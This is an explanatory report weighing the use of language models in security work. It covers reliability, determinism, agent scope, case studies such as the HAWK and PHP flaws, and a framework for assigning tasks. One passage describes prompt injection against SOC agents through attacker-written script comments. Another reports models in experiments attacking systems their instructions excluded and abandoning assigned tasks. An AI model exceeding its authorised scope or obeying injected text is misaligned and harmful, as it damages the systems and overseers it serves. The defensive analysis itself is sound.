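# Using large language models in cybersecurity: the debate over reliability, determinism and task scope

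## Security work, language models and the three disputed properties

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a program trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. Security teams use LLMs to look for flaws in software, sort alerts, investigate break-ins and propose repairs. People disagree about whether models belong in work where mistakes have serious consequences. Critics object that a model can be wrong (reliability), can give different answers to the same question (determinism), and can do things nobody asked for once someone connects it to other software (task scope).

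Anyone deciding about a deployment has to distinguish between these complaints, because fixing one often does not help with the others. Telling them apart requires some background on security work and the tools people used for it before language models.

### What security teams do

Much of the work starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended. Security engineers try to find such flaws before attackers do, by reading the code or running the program on unusual inputs. A developer then patches the program, which means changing it to remove the flaw, and much of the difficulty is in keeping everything else working.

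Organisations also pay people to attack their systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes penetration testing as an imitation of real attacks, often on real systems and data. It warns that a test can damage or disable a system, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

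Most of the remaining work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. NIST's newer guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. Some events look harmful, and some of those turn out to be incidents, meaning that they actually or imminently endanger information or systems. In triage, an analyst decides which alerts need action. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), junior analysts usually do the triage and pass anything serious to colleagues who investigate it, while the most experienced analysts handle major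 incidents and search for intruders on their own initiative. Triage is monotonous, and there is too much of it. The survey also cites a figure of 80 per cent for labour's share of a SOC's budget.

Analysts also need threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their current methods and the traces they leave. Nelson and colleagues suggest using it in monitoring because it can expose activity that would otherwise seem harmless. Much of it is prose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *From Texts to Shields* that the reports are long and unstructured, that organisations struggle to act on them quickly, and that they use specialised vocabulary, such as "kill" for stopping a process.

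Incident response begins once the SOC declares an incident. The team contains the attack to stop it from spreading, removes the attacker's foothold and restores what the attack broke. A team may want to leave an intruder in place for a while to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues point out that the delay gives the intruder time to reach other systems.

### The tools already in use

Many of the established tools for this work are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input and settings. Static analysis, often called SAST (static application security testing), checks source code against fixed rules without running it. For example, a rule might flag every place where text from a web form goes straight into a database command. In network security, a detection signature is a stored pattern that matches a known attack. Habibzadeh and colleagues list Snort and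 Suricata as widely supported open-source tools that rely mainly on signatures. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from across an organisation, compares them with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises alerts.

A response playbook is a script that lists the actions to take when a particular event occurs. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks automatically. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, gives examples of these actions, including quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking a user's credentials.

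These tools can be unreliable too, and the same guidance describes how they fail. If the rules are not sensitive enough, the SIEM raises no alert during a real attack. If they are too sensitive, it produces false positives, reports of an attack or flaw that is not there, and staff who have to review hundreds of them start to miss the real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate considers oversensitive rules the more common problem. A badly configured SOAR platform can also misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack and isolate the system concerned, which disrupts the service it provides. When a fixed script is at fault, the failure is repeatable. For example, a playbook that cuts off the payroll server because payday traffic looks suspicious will do so again next payday.

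Nelson and colleagues, writing for NIST, still suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also want incident handlers to be able to choose containment actions themselves.

The fuzzer, a respected security tool, is not deterministic. It runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. The popular "coverage-guided" kind tracks which inputs reach new parts of the code and makes further random changes to those. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) count fuzzing among the most effective automated ways to discover vulnerabilities and show how hard it is to reproduce a run exactly.

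Fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, isn't enough to make a fuzzer's runs repeatable. Many fuzzers prioritise inputs that the program processes quickly, and processing time varies with the hardware, the operating system and even the temperature of the room. A tiny difference in timing leads the fuzzer to pick a different input to work on, so the inputs derived from it differ too and the two runs diverge. This happened even with Bloaty, a program that scored 100 per cent on the fuzzer's own measure of stability. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a comparison of five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 trials of 24 hours each, which takes 55,200 hours of processor time.

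The security field does not object to randomness in general. A fuzzer uses randomness in its search, but it produces an input that crashes the program, and an engineer can usually rerun that input to reproduce the crash. A model's claim that a line of code is unsafe doesn't come with a similar way to check it unless someone arranges for one.

### From model to agent

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes a model on its own as taking text in, putting text out and stopping. To do more, the model needs a harness, the ordinary software that supplies prompts and tools and carries out the model's requests. Model and harness together make an agent, which chooses actions, runs tools and reads the results in a loop until it stops. Hugging Face admits that usage is unsettled. Some engineers use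 "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the part that runs the loop. Here "harness" covers both.

Suppose a SIEM rule fires because a laptop in the accounts department has run a disguised script and then contacted an unfamiliar address. The SIEM opens a ticket, which the harness combines with written instructions and a list of available tools and sends to the model. The model returns a structured request to look up the address in a threat-intelligence database. The harness performs the lookup, adds the result to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model then returns a request for the laptop's recent logins, followed by one for the script itself. After a few rounds, it outputs a finding that the address belongs to a known criminal group, that the script resembles that group's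 earlier ones, and that the SOC should disconnect the laptop from the network.

The harness determines what happens next. If its designers gave it a disconnect tool and permission to use it, the laptop goes offline within seconds. Otherwise, the proposal waits in an analyst's queue. The model's output may be identical in both cases.

An organisation can put a check between the model's request and the harness's execution of it, but this division is easy to overlook. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies describe agentic systems as relying on a model to interpret the state of the world, "make decisions and take actions". That description is fair for the system as a whole, but it does not separate the request from the execution.

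Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a closing message that the laptop is offline is only model output, and the analyst has to check the network to confirm it.

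### Reliability, determinism and task scope

Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly under the conditions in which people use it. A single number rarely captures this for tools that report findings, so evaluators use two, precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the tool reports. POSTECH (2024), a South Korean university, teaches them to its computer security students as the quality and the quantity of identification, respectively. If a program contains 20 flaws and a tool reports 25, of which 10 are real, its precision is 40 per cent (10 of 25) and its recall is 50 per cent (10 of 20). The other 15 reports are false positives. A tool can raise its recall by reporting everything, but this lowers its precision. In alert triage, poor recall means that intrusions go unnoticed, and poor precision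 means that analysts waste time on false alarms.

Determinism, a property of the static rules and playbooks above, means that the same input always gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct. Its absence shows up as run-to-run variation, the measured difference between the results of repeated runs on the same input. Language models' results usually vary, partly because operators let the software choose among the likely tokens with some randomness. Li and colleagues call the models "infamous for their inconsistency issues" and treat this as an obstacle to using them in mission-critical work. They rightly raise factual errors as a separate problem.

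Task scope is the set of goals, systems, data and actions that an organisation has authorised a model to deal with. The idea is much older than language models. Penetration testers work under rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test starts. In the same manual, Scarfone and colleagues say that managers give their approval during a planning phase, before any testing happens. They also advise people who probe wireless networks to avoid accidentally scanning the neighbours' equipment. Scanning it would be wrong even if the tester found a real flaw there.

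A deterministic tool can be less reliable than one whose results vary. For example, a web application lets customers upload files, and a flaw in the upload code allows an attacker to overwrite the server's own files. A static analysis rule is deterministic, but it misses the flaw in all ten checks of the code because its author did not foresee this pattern. A language model checks the same code ten times and reports the flaw in seven of the runs. Its results vary, but it is more reliable than the rule for this flaw. A team that runs the model only once still has roughly a three in ten chance of missing the flaw.

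An agent using the same model to review the code might find the flaw, describe it correctly and then change the live server's settings to block all uploads. Despite the accurate finding, customers who can't upload their files would have reason to complain, as would the manager, who authorised only a code review. The playbook that isolates the payroll server is the reverse case, because the organisation authorised the action but the judgement behind it was wrong.

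Determinism alone is therefore an odd goal. An engineer could make the system fully repeatable by storing the model's first answer about the upload code and returning it every time, but there would be a three in ten chance that the stored answer missed the flaw.

People were asking where models could be trusted with security work well before agents were common. At a workshop in August and September 2023, recorded in the National Academies' *Large Language Models and Cybersecurity* (2024), Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits argued that models were best suited to tasks that need broad knowledge and can tolerate mistakes. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University contrasted impressive demonstrations with weaker systematic results, including a study in which a group of models appeared to have repaired 8 of 12 vulnerable files but had repaired only 6. Adam Troy of Microsoft said that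 people had to be involved in every high-risk situation for now, and Jayesh Govindarajan of Salesforce suggested asking whether an action is reversible when deciding if a model could complete it without oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later advised organisations on how to use agents in cyber defence, and its suggestions included live monitoring and a means of halting the agents.

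## The arguments for and against using language models in security-critical work

People in this debate disagree about how far to trust a model's output before a person or another tool has checked it. Hardly anyone wants to keep models out of security work altogether or let them run it unsupervised. Many of the participants sell models, security products or consulting, which influences which successes and failures they publicise, though it doesn't make them wrong.

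### Attackers' speed and defenders' workload

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency with no product to sell, makes one of the fullest cases for adoption in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, its May 2026 guidance for senior security staff. The guidance begins with attackers, who use models to scout targets, write attack tools and analyse stolen data. This shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and teams that rely on manual work then struggle to decide what matters and to cover everything consistently. The agency suggests using models at every stage of defence, from deciding which patches to install first to running several response playbooks at once when incidents coincide.

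The guidance illustrates these uses with invented scenarios, not all of which are convincing. In one, a model reviewing a developer's change notices that a new feature stores users' input in a database without validating it. The agency expects traditional checks to miss this, but tracing unvalidated input into a database is close to a standard task for static analysis. The agency's case is stronger for flaws in business logic, where the code works as written but the design is wrong. For example, a shop's website that lets a customer claim the same refund twice might not break any general rule about safe code.

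Attackers use language models. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier writes that government and criminal hackers already attack systems with AI, and that automatic exploitation gives unskilled attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. Abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed a more limited effect in mid-2025. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito reviewed them in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) and found attackers speeding up familiar work without inventing new kinds of attack.

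Searchlight Cyber, a security firm, has since used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a chain of flaws in WordPress, the software behind about a third of websites. The chain lets an outsider run code on the server. The firm described the work as a $25 experiment and warned that criminals can use the same workflow. It published the flaws on 17 July 2026, and Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* later reported that attackers were using them to install webshells, small programs for controlling a server remotely. Both companies sell security services, so they benefit when people are alarmed about such attacks.

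Wiz observed attackers exploiting a flaw after its publication, which supports the case for faster patching more directly than the claim that criminals use models to find flaws. In Searchlight Cyber's other example, its team used models to help find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, and then learned that attackers had already been exploiting one of them for two months. The example does not show whether those attackers used a model.

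Even if attackers use models heavily, defenders shouldn't necessarily use them in the same way. An attacker whose tool fails against nine targets loses little and can move on to a tenth, while a defender whose tool wrongly isolates nine servers has caused nine outages. The Australian Signals Directorate wants people to approve high-impact actions, and would let a model act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

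The second argument for adoption is that security workers have too many alerts and too much code to read. Happe cites an estimate by ISC2, a professional body, that the world is short of 4.7 million security workers and that the gap is growing by 19.1 per cent a year. ISC2 trains and certifies such workers, so it may benefit from a high estimate, but complaints about the workload are widespread.

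However, models can also add to the material people must review. In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI began a joint project to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. It also warns that the volunteers and small teams who maintain such software must separate the real flaws from "plausible-sounding false positives". OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers are already sorting through more reports with the same limited time, and the project has security engineers review findings first. The admission is more credible because both companies are promoting the project. A model saves labour only if checking its output takes less time than doing the reading without it.

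### HAWK and PHP

Supporters' best evidence is that models have found flaws that experts and fixed rules had missed. One was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody altered it). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

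HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could mount an attack, but not whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently for HAWK. The model found one. The expected computation needed to recover a key from a small version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, and its small keys were much of its appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security vendor Entrust, Greg Wetmore (2026) called this encouraging because the evaluation process had worked. No system had to change because nobody had deployed HAWK.

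Anthropic was describing its own product and chose which result to publish, so the HAWK case is weak evidence of how often the model is wrong. In Anthropic's account, two copies of the model worked on the central idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other found a way to exploit it. A team that had run only the first copy might have concluded that HAWK was sound.

The HAWK attack was also easy to check, because it runs as a program from start to finish. Anthropic's second result, in which the same model improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, was harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and the weakened version has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The model took a week to find the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Specialists might have been quicker, since the researchers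 were not cryptographers, but Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck.

The programming language PHP is used by roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Wiz, one of the finders, ranked them among the most severe flaws "arguably in software history" (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*).

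AI deserves only part of the credit for finding the flaws, though, because one had already come up in 2024, around the time of an outside security audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a statement from the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. The security team couldn't agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing websites or creating new problems, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code on a server. Work stopped and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. These reports made the full danger clear, and the security team made the repair its top priority. The foundation called the earlier delay "a structural failure", according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected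 security hole* (2026).

Many people feared that attackers would exploit the flaw before sites installed the fix. Rumours spread two days before the release, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and another firm, Chainguard, released software containing the fix early, which allowed attackers to study it while most users were still waiting. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* that the FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update at once. The Finnish government's website was among those that went partly offline. About 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP used versions too old to receive a fix, although not all were necessarily vulnerable.

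Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw attempts to exploit the flaws. Scribner wrote a day after the release that many organisations had so far avoided massive harm, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The disruption caused by efforts to prevent a catastrophe was more evident than the catastrophe itself. WordPress users fared worse, as attackers broke into servers after the WordPress disclosure.

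The PHP case supports the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that identifying vulnerabilities does not by itself strengthen security, since people had known about one of the flaws for two years without becoming any safer. Schneier points out that defenders gain an advantage by patching a flaw, because this permanently denies it to attackers, but he is less confident that models will repair software as easily as they find faults in it. Repairs require more testing and a better understanding of the whole system, and customers often delay installing them for fear of breaking something.

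### Human inconsistency

Supporters can also use HAWK and PHP to argue that critics compare models with an ideal reviewer who doesn't exist. Expert cryptographers missed HAWK's weakness through two rounds of review. PHP's engineers saw one of the flaws but misjudged its importance. Analysts get tired, and two analysts can interpret the same alert differently.

Expert human reviewers also vary in their answers, so variation alone is not a good reason to reject models. Even Liran Tal, a developer who criticises model-based scanning, rates the repeatability of expert human review only as "medium" in *LLM Security Automation Isn't a Drop-In Scanner Yet*. He rates model-assisted review "low–medium", and only with engineering effort. These ratings are his judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the repeatability of the two differs only in degree.

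However, human inconsistency doesn't show that models are better, and human and model errors can have different consequences. If one analyst misreads a certain type of alert, a colleague on the next shift may catch the mistake, but if thousands of organisations use the same model, they may all misread that type of alert, and an attacker who discovers the weakness can use it against all of them.

### The objections

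Critics reply that a report can be convincing without being proven. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at Trail of Bits, gives an example. Vendetect, the engineer's tool for detecting copied source code, crashed when a developer used it, and the developer asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself), since too much recursion can crash a Python program, and submitted a detailed bug report with an extensive repair. The engineer found the explanation plausible, and the repair did stop the crash.

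Claude's rewrite also broke a working function and left Vendetect with no output. The function had not caused the crash, because its inputs kept the recursion shallow. The crash arose because two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capitalisation, and the Mac's file system treated them as the same name. This is a single anecdote, and Trail of Bits has a commercial interest in its lesson, since it sells software assurance and ends the article by inviting readers to get in touch about verification. But many engineers would have accepted that the code was repaired once the crash had stopped.

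The objection is weaker where someone will test a model's guess anyway. Happe argues that a few invented facts do limited harm in penetration testing, because human testers also form hypotheses and try them. If a model wrongly suggests that a server has a certain weakness, the attempt to exploit it usually fails and the tester moves on. But nobody tests a wrong suggestion that an alert is harmless, because closing the alert ends the investigation.

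Security teams also have to be able to justify their decisions afterwards. If a team cuts off a supplier during an incident, the supplier, a regulator or a court may ask why. Tal argues that a team that can't reproduce a finding on demand can't assign accountability or defend its audit trail. Happe asks who pays if a model runs a destructive command during a test, and what would happen if the client were a power plant.

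An audit does not require a decision to be reproducible, though. A human analyst's decision cannot be rerun either, so an auditor reads the analyst's notes and checks whether the evidence justified the decision. A team could audit a model's decisions the same way if it kept the model's inputs, tool requests and outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends asking vendors whether they can reconstruct these after an incident, and it leaves responsibility for the outcome with people. Such records answer much of the objection about reproducibility, but not all of it. Even a complete log shows only which text preceded a decision, and the model's explanation may be more convincing than the evidence justifies.

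The most awkward objection for SOCs is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model will read to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A defender's model reads attackers' emails, scripts and file names all day, so attackers write part of its input. For example, an attacker could add a comment to a malicious script saying that it is an approved test and that the alert needs no further action. Happe notes that a security agent combines private data, untrusted content, powerful actions and a connection to the outside world, so a hijacked agent would be valuable to an attacker. Schneier, who is optimistic about AI in defence overall, isn't sure anyone will ever solve prompt injection. More accurate models don't necessarily remove this problem, because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying.

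The evidence that staff will lose their skills is thinner. Happe cites research on students who relied on models while learning, whose situation differs from that of experienced analysts at work. The mechanism is still plausible. If a model takes over triage from junior analysts, it is unclear where future senior analysts will learn to recognise an attack. Happe also observes that using autonomous agents successfully depends on oversight by highly skilled people. If he is right, an organisation could lose the expertise it needs to use its model safely, and notice only when the model fails.

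Finally, a static analysis tool can only run its rules, whereas a general model with a command line can attempt almost anything the command line permits. In earlier experiments, Happe and colleagues told models to attack only machines within a laboratory network, but some models attacked systems that the instructions explicitly excluded. In another case, a model abandoned its assigned task for an unrelated one. Later sections cover this problem, including an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

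Supporters can reply that the harness, not the prompt, should limit what the model can do, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends minimal privileges and technical restrictions. But in the Directorate's own example of an attack simulation, the model has "relatively broad permissions" so that it can connect weaknesses across the network. Those permissions make the model useful but also increase the damage it could do, a trade-off that careful configuration cannot entirely remove.

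### Models to explore, deterministic tools to decide

To address these objections, Tal proposes using the model as an assistant instead of a scanner. A static analysis tool and other repeatable checks that use few resources would run on every code change and could block it. The model would run only on riskier changes, such as a new login system or a large rewrite, and suggest where to look. Findings reported only by the model would stay "unverified" until someone attached a proof, such as a failing test or a working exploit.

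Tal's case is partly practical. A model-based review of a medium-sized codebase can take minutes where an established scanner takes seconds, and developers skip slow checks. Unless the team builds its own caching, it also pays for the whole review again even if nothing has changed. Tal compares the model to an expensive microscope, which nobody would install in place of a smoke detector.

Trail of Bits comes to a similar conclusion from experience writing code. Its engineer uses models extensively and finds them useful for routine code and bug hunting, but recommends treating their output like the work of a junior developer on the first day, reviewing it thoroughly and not merging it without tests. In the longer run, the engineer wants tools that can prove mathematically that a change has preserved a program's behaviour.

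This compromise is sensible, but it works only if someone writes a new deterministic test for each flaw the model suggests. For the double-refund flaw, a tester would request the same refund twice and check whether the money went out twice. If an existing scanner had to confirm every finding, the model would be pointless, because its main attraction is that it finds flaws the scanner's rules miss.

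Alerts are harder to fit into this scheme because no test can settle them the way a working exploit settles a claim about code. If an employee's account logs in from Lisbon at three in the morning, for example, the user could be a thief or the employee on holiday. The SOC can phone the employee, but it can't do this for every alert. Much of a SOC's work therefore still depends on a person to make the final judgement, and the objections about fatigue and lost skills apply again.

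### The compiler dispute

An argument about whether determinism matters in itself underlies the compromise. It began with an analogy between language models and compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions almost directly, in assembly language, and some resisted when languages like C took over. Enthusiasts say that models are the next step, with plain English as the programming language, and that today's sceptics resemble the assembly programmers who distrusted C.

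Trail of Bits rejects the analogy between compilers and language models. A compiler may reorder or simplify a program's instructions, but it has to preserve what the program does, and if it fails, everyone agrees the compiler has a bug. The company admits exceptions, such as cryptographic code, which must take the same time whatever its input so that attackers can't learn secrets from the timing. Until recently, programmers had no good way to make a compiler preserve that property. Models offer no comparable guarantee even in ordinary cases. A request to "add error handling" might produce input checks in one run and logging in another, and the English wording doesn't specify which the programmer wanted.

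The engineer also tried an apparently unambiguous request, asking Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, to translate a one-line C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three produced the same obvious translation, with no warning that the two versions can behave differently. C integers of this type have a maximum value, and the language doesn't define what happens if the addition exceeds it, whereas Python integers keep growing. The Python version would therefore break any code that relied on the number wrapping round to a large negative value, as it does with some compilers.

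In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Vivek Haldar defends the analogy with compilers against such complaints, though he doesn't name Trail of Bits. He says he meant only that models raise the level of abstraction, not that they share every property of compilers. He also argues that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Much of what an ordinary computer does is already unpredictable, such as the order in which it runs concurrent tasks and when it clears unused memory. Programmers manage this with safeguards, and Haldar would manage models with clear specifications, tests and feedback, including from people. He says code suits this approach especially well because anyone can run it and see whether it works.

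Haldar is right that unpredictability alone doesn't disqualify a component, and Trail of Bits' own examples support him. The problem in both was that nothing guaranteed the models would preserve meaning, not that their output varied. The three models agreed with each other about the C function, and in the Vendetect case Claude would have been just as wrong if it had produced the same repair every time. Trail of Bits calls determinism the fundamental distinction, but its argument depends much more on the guarantee that meaning is preserved.

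Haldar's comparisons have weaknesses too. Memory clean-up may happen at an unpredictable moment, but the programming language still specifies what the program should compute. No such specification limits a model's output, so correctness depends entirely on the tests. Redundancy also depends on parts failing independently. If three components each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. But three models from three companies missed the same difference between C and Python, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

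The dispute is therefore about whether tests are good enough. Vendetect's existing tests caught Claude's mistake, which supports Haldar's position, but Tal cites BaxBench, a benchmark that has models write the server side of web applications for 392 tasks and then runs expert-written exploits against the results. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed their functional tests. Passing functional tests is therefore weak evidence that code resists attack. Haldar could fairly answer that the specification should include security tests too, but someone has to think of an attack before writing a test for it.

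### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. Trail of Bits writes that models are "not even close" to a human's error rate, but it gives no figures and was writing about older models, so the claim may no longer hold. Researchers could compare the error rates on a given task. They could also measure whether analysts who work with models become worse at spotting attacks without them, and whether flaws are being fixed as fast as they are found. Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection is also a factual question, although it may stay open for a long time.

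Some disagreements would remain even with better figures, because organisations differ in which errors they can tolerate. Suppose a trial showed that an agent isolates a compromised machine in two minutes, compared with forty for analysts, but that one in fifty of the machines it isolates is healthy. An online retailer might accept that rate because a mistake would inconvenience only a few staff. A hospital might refuse because the healthy machine could be displaying a patient's test results. Trail of Bits' suggestion that a model should ideally make fewer errors than a person is also a choice of standard, and a bank that must justify each decision to a regulator could reasonably want more.

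In practice the two kinds of disagreement get mixed up, as they did at PHP. In 2024 its security team argued about whether fixing a flaw that nobody knew how to exploit was worth the risk of breaking websites. The team didn't know whether an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Once the reports of August 2026 had answered that question, the team no longer disagreed about whether to make the repair, though it was still hard to make without breaking things.

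## Deciding which security tasks to give to a model

How much error an organisation can tolerate depends on the task. A hospital that won't let an agent isolate machines might still let it search the booking software for flaws, where a false report wastes an hour of an engineer's time. The first practical step is therefore to decide on each task separately, and five questions cover most of what matters.

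### Five questions for each task

It helps to split a job into steps first, because one job can contain several tasks with different risks. Handling a suspicious email, for example, includes reading it, judging whether it is malicious and deleting copies from other people's inboxes. The organisation can then ask the same questions about each step:

1. What does a wrong answer cost? A missed attack and a false alarm usually cost different amounts, so they need separate estimates.
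2. Can someone check the output cheaply? The check has to take much less time than doing the task without the model.
3. Can someone undo the action? The answer should include how long that takes and what goes wrong in the meantime.
4. How fast does someone need to decide? The comparison is between the time a person would take and the time an attacker needs to do serious harm.
5. Does the input come from an adversary? If so, the model's accuracy on ordinary input is a poor guide, because an attacker can keep trying until something fools it.

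Speakers at the 2023 National Academies workshop had already suggested versions of the first and third questions. The answers to the questions also affect one another. An easy check can compensate for serious errors, as it did with the HAWK attack. Being able to undo an action helps little if nobody will notice that the action was wrong.

The answers below are judgements about a typical organisation.

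| Task | Cost of a wrong answer | Cheap check? | Can someone undo it? | Time to decide | Adversary's input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code for flaws | A missed flaw stays in the program; a false report wastes an engineer's time | Often, for reported flaws; no, for missed ones | Yes, a report changes nothing | Usually days | Sometimes, in code from outsiders |
| Summarising an incident | Responders follow a wrong lead or overlook part of the break-in | Partly, if each statement points to a log entry | Yes, until someone acts on it | Minutes to hours | Yes, in logs, emails and scripts |
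| Closing alerts automatically | An intruder goes unnoticed, perhaps for months | No | Only if someone discovers the mistake | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Isolating a machine | A healthy machine goes offline, or an attack spreads | Partly, but checking takes time | Usually, within minutes | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Changing a safety system in a plant | Injury, death or wrecked equipment | No, engineers must review and test it | The setting, yes; the damage, no | Weeks for a planned change | Possibly, if attackers have reached the plant's network |

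Searching code is the easiest of these tasks to give to a model, if the model only reports what it finds. Whether the model should also repair the code is a separate question with a different answer, because a repair can cause new problems. PHP's maintainers, for example, found that every available repair risked breaking websites.

An incident summary also changes nothing by itself, but responders act on it. They can check each statement in the summary quickly if the model has to cite the log entry that supports it. Omissions are harder to catch, so someone who has read the underlying evidence should still decide when the incident is over.

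The table suggests caution about automating the closing of alerts, even though it looks like dull clerical work. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a month, 10 of them real attacks, and a model closes 9,000 alerts, including one of the real ones. An analyst who rereads a random 90 of the closed alerts has a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake. An analyst who rereads all 9,000 would find it, but would use up the time the model was supposed to save.

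Isolating a machine is more drastic, but in some ways it is a better task to give to a model. If the agent disconnects a healthy laptop, its owner will soon complain and a technician can reconnect it. Isolation does worst on the fifth question, because an attacker who knows that the agent disconnects suspicious machines could fake suspicious behaviour on the payroll server to get it taken offline.

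### Safety decisions in industrial plants

Government agencies have given their firmest answer on the last task in the table, which involves operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology*. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing an accident at a dam or a wastewater works.

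Their two reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that a model can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer. Hallucination is dangerous even when a person makes the final decision, since an operator who trusts an invented pressure reading may open the wrong valve. This argument has little to do with randomness, since a model that gave the same false reading every time would be no safer.

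According to other parts of the guidance, AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements, and auditors struggle with decisions nobody can explain. False alarms distract operators, who may also lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

The agencies also list example uses of AI by level in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing up an industrial site's computers. At level 0 in a water company, for example, a pump's sensors supply data for training predictive models, which forecast or classify measurements and don't produce text. At level 1, the pump's controller may run a small predictive model that detects anomalies or helps keep the pump in a known safe state. At level 2, where staff supervise a single process, a predictive model can alert them to early signs of a fault. Level 3 covers the whole site, and AI there can predict from past records when the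 pump will need maintenance, or offer recommendations to operators.

Language models typically appear only at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they might improve the company's workflows using data exported from the plant. AI at these levels can also compare plant data with office data to detect attacks. This arrangement fits the five questions well because someone can still correct a bad report on the business network, whereas a wrong answer at level 1 could damage the pump before anyone has read it.

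The agencies want plants to push data out to the AI, so that it never needs a permanent connection into the plant's network, and to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. They also want a person involved in critical actions, but warn that when AI directly influences the controls, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a supervisor may step in too late.

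The agencies' worked example is a much safer task. A fictional company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and it decides beforehand that downtime must fall by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The main risk the agencies identify is replacing equipment too early. The company's engineers would have weeks to inspect the generator before paying for a replacement.

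The boundary between security and safety is less clear than the advice suggests. If an agent isolates a workstation that displays the pump's pressure, the operators can no longer monitor the pump. The agencies list "autonomous defense" of both office and plant systems among the examples at levels 4 and 5. Anyone trying this would first have to work out which computers the operators depend on.

### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

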